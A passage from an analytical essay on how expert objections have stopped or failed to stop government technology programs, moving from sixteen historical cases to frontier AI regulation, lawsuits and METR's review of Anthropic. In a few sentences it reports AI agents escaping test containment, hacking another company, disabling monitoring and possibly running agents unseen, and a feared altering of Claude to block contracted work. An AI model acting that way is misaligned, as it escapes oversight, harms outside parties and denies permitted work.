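These were survey answers, and officials lost nothing by giving them. It is also unclear whether the officials disliked being tested or doubted the study. In May 2026 Briscese and List published a plan for a further experiment to find out.

The quality of the evidence seems to matter less than scientists might hope. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked 1,713 American local officials to choose between imaginary programs with randomly varied descriptions. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a program with a large reported benefit than one with no benefit. Favourable rather than unfavourable politics added about 9 points. Whether the evidence came from a randomised experiment or a focus group made almost no difference. Officials even rated a study as more trustworthy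 when it reported a large effect.

Fewer than 1% of the officials contacted took part, and nearly three-quarters of those who did were Democrats, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But the pattern suggests that objecting to a study's method does little good, because it leaves the large estimate of the benefit unchanged. An official who hears that the true benefit is close to zero has much more reason to act.

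Habit can matter more than evidence in what governments adopt. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested new wording for letters and emails. The cities adopted 30% of the versions that clearly worked and 25% of those that appeared to make things worse. They adopted the new version 67% of the time when they were already sending the letter and only had to change its wording, but 12% of the time when the trial had required a new letter. Forecasters had expected a gap of about 11 percentage points, not 55.

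The inertia that keeps officials from adopting useful programs could also make them slow to end useless ones. It may also explain why critics do better when they can propose a change to an existing routine. *Improving Officials’ Use of Evidence* (2026) found that information about ways to prevent violence against women slightly raised Colombian municipal officials' willingness to try them, and that practical guidance on how to do so increased the effect. The cryptographers who published a working protocol for contact tracing gave ministers the same kind of practical help.

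Who delivers the evidence also matters. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) studied 5,678 Spanish municipalities. They sent some of them identical advice that improving their Wikipedia pages would attract tourists, and sent the rest nothing. Advice from a think tank or newspaper on the local government's side of politics raised adoption by more than 65% compared with no advice, while advice from the opposite side had no detectable effect. In a separate survey, they gave 1,600 local policymakers evidence that a policy that sounded beneficial did harm. Policymakers were much more likely to change their minds if the evidence came from an organisation on their own side or one without obvious politics.

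That result fits several of the historical cases. The Pentagon chose SERVE's reviewers itself. Conservative groups signed the main coalition letter against Total Information Awareness, so Republican senators heard criticism of the program from allies as well as opponents.

### Sixteen cases side by side

The table below compares the main cases on five features. An objection concerns a program's own specification if it disputes something the sponsor had promised or designed. A decision is near if someone had to act soon for the program to continue. A decider is free to refuse if no law or higher authority required the program. An affected public is organised if the people likely to suffer, or groups acting for them, were campaigning at the time. An alternative is another way, available at the time of the decision, to do at least part of the program's job.

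| Case | Aimed at own specification | Decision near | Free to refuse | Organised public | Ready alternative | At once | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Remote sites | Narrowed | Closed in the 1970s; revived as SDI |
| Supersonic airliner, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing jets | Cancelled | Not revived |
| SDI, 1983 | Partly | No | Partly | No | None | Continued | Narrowed; main goal revived in 2025 |
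| Clipper, 1994 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Software encryption | Replaced | Successors cancelled; demands for access returned |
| Energy Department polygraphs, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Security file reviews | Narrowed | Some random tests kept |
| Other agencies' polygraphs, 2003 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Other security checks | Unaffected | Expanded at the Pentagon |
| Total Information Awareness, 2003 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Replaced | Continued at the NSA |
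| SERVE, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Postal votes | Cancelled | Not revived by the Pentagon |
| Extreme vetting, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Human analysts | Narrowed | Automated screening returned in 2025 |
| PRECOBS, Germany, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary police work | Cancelled | No known return |
| Chicago's heat list, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Ordinary police work | Cancelled | No known return |
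| Los Angeles policing software, 2019–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Existing crime data | Replaced | Successor kept |
| British tracing app, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Google/Apple design | Replaced | Second design kept until the app closed |
| English exam grades, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teachers' grades | Cancelled | Not revived |
| EU message scanning, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary scanning | Narrowed | Still under negotiation |
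| Golden Dome, 2025 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Existing interceptors | Continued | Too early to tell |

Many of these entries are judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended. The features also affect one another, because critics sometimes create the decision point that later helps them. For example, Congress set the deadline that forced the Energy Department to reconsider its polygraphs partly because scientists had complained.

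### What goes with stopping, and with staying stopped

An approaching decision is the feature most clearly linked to a program being changed. In all twelve cases where someone soon had to act, the sponsor narrowed, replaced or cancelled the program. SDI, Golden Dome and polygraph testing outside the Energy Department faced no such decision, or a less pressing one, and all three continued. Robodebt fits this pattern because it could run for years without anyone deciding to continue it. Oregon does not fit, because its department acted quickly with no obvious deadline.

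Organised public opposition is less important than the two multi-case studies might suggest. Officials cancelled SERVE, PRECOBS and Chicago's list without it, although a few critics were active in each place. Protest mattered most where the sponsor was determined to continue, as with Sentinel and the exam grades. It also tends to change which problem officials think they are solving. In Sentinel's case, for example, the Army moved the warheads away from the suburbs and kept the rest of the system.

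Officials could easily answer objections that misdescribed a program's design. DARPA, for example, could truthfully say that it did not plan to score every American each month. But a precise objection was not enough to cancel a program. Ten cases had a precise objection along with an upcoming decision, a decision-maker free to decide either way, and an alternative to the program, and only five of those ten ended in cancellation.

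Those five programs are the supersonic airliner, SERVE, PRECOBS, Chicago's list and the exam algorithm, and none is known to have come back. In each case, the sponsor could do without the program. Airlines had other planes, soldiers could vote by post, and schools went back to exams. Where a program returned or carried on elsewhere, a powerful office still wanted what the program had promised and could not get it from the alternative. The NSA still wanted to find unknown terrorists, immigration officials wanted to screen far more people than 180 analysts could follow, and police forces wanted to read encrypted messages.

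The reason officials gave for stopping may matter too. ICE said it stopped because it could find no suitable product, a reason that no longer applied once companies began to sell one. The Pentagon said it gave up SERVE because it could not assure the legitimacy of votes, a reason that did not depend on what suppliers could offer. The argument that a technology isn't ready is therefore likely to weaken as the technology improves.

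### Do only weak programs fall?

A sceptic could argue that most of the programs in the table fell because they were already weak, and that officials cited the technical objections in press releases because they sounded respectable.

Governments often kept technology that worked badly. The National Research Council's criticism of polygraph screening applied about equally to the CIA and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, but only the Energy Department cut its program. Robodebt lasted for years although its method was plainly unsound. In the letter-writing trials, cities adopted versions that seemed ineffective almost as often as versions that worked.

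The sceptic has a much better case if "weak" means lacking support. Clipper had almost no customers. Total Information Awareness had a director whom senators distrusted, PredPol faced a budget crisis, and the grant funding Chicago's list was running out. Even SERVE, where the experts' influence is clearest, was a small project that the Pentagon could easily give up. Experts alone did not stop a program that powerful people badly wanted in any of the sixteen cases. Nixon wanted the supersonic airliner and lost it, but by then economists, environmentalists and senators worried about the budget also opposed it.

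But this version could become circular if a program is judged weak because it fell. The Energy Department's polygraphs are a fair test, since their political strength was visible beforehand. Congress had ordered them and later extended the order, yet the Department still cut them heavily after the National Research Council's study. Ministers also firmly backed the English exam algorithm, but it was pupils' anger that overcame their support.

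Weak programs also don't end on their own. SERVE would very probably have collected real votes in 2004 if four of its reviewers had kept quiet. The Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* argues that a government experiment quickly gains organised groups on every side, each with its own evidence, and evaluation becomes endless renegotiation. This is a think tank's argument, not a measurement, but it matches the history of missile defence, which has had contractors, laboratories and congressional supporters for decades.

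A program's political strength therefore depends partly on its age, and experts have more influence before it has acquired staff, suppliers and users. Lists of abandoned systems undercount early cancellations, because a proposal dropped in a meeting seldom reaches a newspaper or an incident database. Most of the systems on those lists had already been deployed. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, organisations had abandoned most of the twelve projects before putting them into use.

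## Expert warnings about frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so there is usually no government program to cancel. Experts who think the work is dangerous have to persuade governments to restrain the companies. Since March 2023 they have asked for measures ranging from a worldwide pause to published safety plans, and governments have adopted some of the milder ones.

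### Letters and bills

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company four months later. The signatories had a precise demand, but there was no pending decision for them to influence, and any company that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others.

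In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy because it did not commit them to anything. That autumn President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* attributes both, along with the testing rules in the EU's AI Act, to behind-the-scenes lobbying by experts. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, and the EU began weakening and delaying its act.

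In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to make the largest AI developers guard against mass casualties and similar disasters. Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and some prominent academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it selected models by their size and training cost, which are only proxies for danger, and that a smaller model used for sensitive work might do more harm.

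Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to lead a group of experts advising on what the state should do instead. Their report emphasised openness, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on it for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required, though companies could redact parts | Required, though companies can redact parts |
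| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost for a first offence | $1 million per violation |

The experts' influence on SB 53 is well documented, but the governor had picked them, much as the Pentagon had picked the reviewers of its SERVE voting system. The law gives the public more information about what the companies are doing but leaves the companies to decide whether to go ahead.

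In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. A year later, Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress still had not regulated the technology, although Democrats had just won control of Congress and were stressing the need for regulation.

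### November 2026

On 12 November four nonprofits sought much of what the letters had failed to get by asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, the nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and list practices they consider unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

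Much of the plaintiffs' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, which makes it hard for the defendants to call the danger imaginary. But a judge would still have to find that building these models breaks the law. The plaintiffs are also asking one judge for far more than Newsom was willing to sign in 2024.

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a narrower case. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has become a public nuisance. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California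 sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It cited its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The reply is a fair argument for industry-wide rules, but it does little to reassure anyone about OpenAI.

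Bonta's case has more in common with the objections that worked in the past than the nonprofits' case does, because it concerns a particular event and a particular set of promises, and a court can compare the two. It may also have the unwelcome effect of leading lawyers at other companies to advise their clients to publish less, since Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures, including its report that agents inside the company had managed to disable monitoring. Both suits are only weeks old, and the defendants have barely begun to answer them.

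On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals.

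Burnham's office traced his warning that AI could outpace human control to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. Burnham asked the institute to publish its briefing, a letter in which its leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). Burnham had another reason to act, since he believed that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

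The compact is still a proposal, and it would not pause anything. The institute is to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In one dispute, the objection came from a developer whose customer was the government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms barred the use of its Claude models in weapons that kill without human control and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". The rest of this account comes from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude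 a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance rest on different kinds of argument. Amodei had said that today's models are not reliable enough to run such weapons, and better models could remove that objection. The objection to mass surveillance is one of principle, because better models would make surveillance more effective. The government argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

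Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

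Anthropic's objection kept the company out of the work but didn't stop it. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days of the refusal. The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program was already using AI to read foreign students' posts, so a government that wants surveillance tools can find other suppliers. A company's refusal is likely to matter more if its rivals also refuse or if Congress writes the same limits into law.

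### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders can judge a released model by using it, but they can't see how fast a laboratory is improving its next one. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had more access than most outsiders. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had already studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running a small number of agents without human knowledge.

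From August to October, METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. At that pace, if a safety team needed a year to understand a new kind of model, capabilities would advance as much in that year as they previously did in two.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment,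 though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

On the main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

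These estimates put Anthropic very close to its threshold, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it has crossed it. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of a doubling.

Anthropic described its position differently in public and in private. Its public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. One of the private indicators implied 1.97. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's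 early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey.

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers could not check most of its findings. METR disclosed in the report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, which is a serious concern because a safety evaluation that helped rivals go faster would defeat its purpose. But such secrecy can backfire. In the 1940s American journals held back papers on nuclear fission, and Soviet physicists took the silence as a sign that fission weapons were worth pursuing, as historians recount in Issues in Science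 and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*.

METR's terms were still better than those offered to advisers in earlier disputes. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed and whether the findings depended on that evidence. Richard Garwin could not reveal his panel's report on the supersonic airliner, and two British statisticians refused to sign a confidentiality agreement about exam grading.

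On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors in an updated prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI that significantly accelerates research and development. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its current models. No source says that METR forced the admission, though the timing suggests it. Anthropic had already written on 2 November that it might soon reach the threshold, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026). It probably knew METR's conclusions by then, because it had the right to redact them before publication, so the two assessments were not independent. The prospectus also put legal pressure on Anthropic, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, whereas Anthropic describes its safety policy as voluntary.

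Meeting the threshold has had little visible effect so far. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to documentation dated 9 November, Anthropic's newest model had not met the threshold, which is consistent with a forecast about later models. The July version of the policy was still in force on 2 December. Anthropic has said it does not plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it may change the policy to preserve human control.

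### Which lessons carry over

In most of the earlier cases, critics told a government that its system would not work, whereas critics of frontier AI usually complain that the systems work too well. So while the objection that the vetting software ICE wanted did not exist weakened as software improved, warnings about AI that speeds up its own development have become more persuasive with each new model.

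The companies' claims about control face a more traditional objection. The companies promise that their models will follow instructions and that people can monitor them, but the AI Security Institute says nobody knows how to ensure that models follow instructions. SERVE's reviewers made the same kind of objection when they argued that no redesign could make voting safe on people's own computers. This objection is also easier to test than a forecast of catastrophe, because an escaped agent leaves records. Critics who want to use the lessons of the earlier cases would do well to start with it.

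Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner even though its supporters warned of competition from Concorde and a Soviet airliner. This is only a weak precedent for AI, because losing the airliner market would have cost America money and prestige, whereas many officials believe that losing the lead in AI would endanger the country. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a closer match, since it let the United States and the Soviet Union both stop without falling behind. But satellites could count missile sites, and no one has an equally simple way to see what a data centre is training.

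Decisions on AI are harder to find than decisions on weapons were when Congress voted every year on a particular weapon. But governments do buy AI systems, license exports of advanced chips and approve data centres, and courts now have two large cases. A stock market listing also required a company to state its position. In the comparison of sixteen cases, every program with a decision coming soon changed in some way, so critics may gain more from creating deadlines than from collecting signatures. A decision can also go against the critic, as when the Pentagon used its power as a buyer to exclude Anthropic.

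The biggest difference is that the sponsors agree with many of the warnings. Brinsa recounts that in September Amodei warned that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors, and urged companies to slow down. No one running Total Information Awareness or SERVE said anything similar. Their agreement makes the warnings more credible, but it has not made any company stop, since each can say it would stop if the others did.

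In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked fellow biologists to halt certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of them did. Federal guidelines based on the scientists' own proposals followed in 1976. Historians writing in Issues in Science and Technology stress that this was only part of the process. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings for months, added its own safety committee and inspections, and allowed the research under an ordinance in 1977. Despite the delay, Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. AI companies have much more money at stake than those university laboratories did, and they have no equivalent of the federal research agency that funded much of the biologists' work.

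### Bob Peurifoy and the bombs

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the military required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million, but it did not say whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. Bill Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, saw that if each of 10,000 weapons carried a one-in-a-million risk, the risk for the arsenal was about one in a hundred. In 1961 a bomber had broken up over North Carolina, and a single switch had prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding.

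Stevens's colleagues burned, crushed and baked weapon parts to see how they would fail. They found, for instance, that a charred circuit board can start to conduct electricity. By 1972 they had a remedy in three parts:

- The weapon arms only on receiving a distinctive signal that no accident is likely to imitate.
- A barrier keeps stray current away from the detonators.
- An essential component is designed to fail early in a fire, before the barrier does.

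Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and read the accident reports, many of which he had never been allowed to see. He had the authority to require the new safeguards in every new design, and he did. Changing the weapons already in service was much harder. When he and a vice-president briefed Sandia's managers in 1974, some objected that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, and others that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway. The armed services controlled the weapons and cared more about whether the weapons would work in a war than about safety. Peurifoy and his allies kept pressing for about sixteen years. In 1990, after the problem had reached Congress and the newspapers, the Pentagon finally took off alert the older weapons that failed the 1968 standards.

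People who work inside AI companies have taken encouragement from this story, and it does support staying in their jobs. Peurifoy saw accident reports that outsiders could not, and he immediately fixed the part of the problem he controlled. But he had advantages that AI insiders lack. His remedy existed, his colleagues had tested it, and it left the military with the same weapons. An engineer who tells an AI company that nobody can yet control its next model has no such remedy to offer. The Sandia engineers were also lucky. Any of the older bombs could have exploded in an accident during those sixteen years. The Cold War was also ending when the Pentagon finally acted, which probably made the decision easier.

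### Lobbying or a mass movement

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has argued that technologies with many uses nearly always spread, so trying to hold AI back would be futile. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replied that the important factors are who builds a technology and why people want to restrain it. He examined technologies with backers or dangers similar to AI's and estimated that protest added 30 to 60 percentage points to the chance that Harvard would abandon a planned experiment on reflecting sunlight, 30 to 50 points to the chance of Europe's unofficial pause on genetically modified crops, and 1 to 15 points to the chance that Sweden would decide not to build nuclear weapons.

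Harrison is open about the weaknesses. He spent only a few hours on each case, had taken part in AI protests himself, and presented his estimates as judgements. He also chose cases in which a technology had been restrained, so they can't show how often protest fails. His best example, the sunlight experiment, involved a university, which cares more about its reputation than a company that has already invested billions does. Still, his work is useful evidence against the claim that strategic technologies can't be restrained. In Kazakhstan, for example, protesters forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989.

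Harrison thinks expert advice and public protest help each other, but many people who work on AI safety have preferred to deal with officials directly. The writer Anton Leicht gives the main reasons in both of Transformer's articles on the subject. Leicht thinks that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. The movement might also take on other demands, such as a ban on new data centres, and stop campaigning about the extinction risk that prompted it.

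Others answer that the quiet approach has already failed. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that a political fund backed by AI investors and executives reports raising more than $75 million, which no group of researchers can match. Alex McCoy, who organises for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate regardless, and that whoever takes part will shape the law. Concerns about jobs, surveillance and children's safety would bring in far more people than concerns about extinction. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most.

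The earlier cases give each side some support. Conservative groups with no special interest in data mining helped to end Total Information Awareness, so broad coalitions can work. Leicht's worry about diluted demands fits the history of Sentinel, where residents' protests got the warheads moved but did not end the program. A campaign against data centres could likewise move the buildings to another county without changing the models. Experts who join such a campaign would need to keep asking for something that relocation cannot satisfy, such as independent testing.

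Protest also carries a risk of being linked to violence, which lobbying mostly avoids. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a man who had posted in the online forum of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause and condemned the attack. Officials who want to ignore the experts can now point to the attack.

### The case against the warnings

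Some critics distrust the people giving the warnings. Matias suspects that some prominent researchers who describe future catastrophes want influence and funding, as he believes Cold War physicists did, and that this attention distracts officials from existing harms. Companies also have a commercial motive, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful tells investors that it is powerful, as 杨 argues about Anthropic's prospectus. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show whether the warnings are true, and some warnings come from organizations that sell no models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

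Other sceptics dispute the danger itself. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will learn to make AI safe, as they did with aircraft. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly, as electricity did, because institutions take decades to adapt, so people will have time to correct mistakes. They also think that restricting AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave everyone else less prepared. METR's findings are evidence against slow technical progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about time depends on how quickly hospitals, courts and armies will hand over important decisions to AI, and the findings are much weaker evidence about that.

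The strongest practical objection to stopping is that it would delay benefits that could save lives. About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths and a one-year pause delayed that benefit by a year, the pause would lead to about 600,000 deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 600,000 in 8 billion, or about one in 13,000. If AI would prevent 10% of all deaths, the pause would have to lower that chance by more than about one in 1,300.

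Anyone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by even one percentage point should therefore accept those losses. But a pause lowers the risk only if everyone near the frontier stops and the time is used to make AI safer. If one country pauses while a less careful rival continues, the risk could stay the same or rise, and the 600,000 deaths would bring no benefit. Two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about a pause if only one of them expects the rival to cheat.
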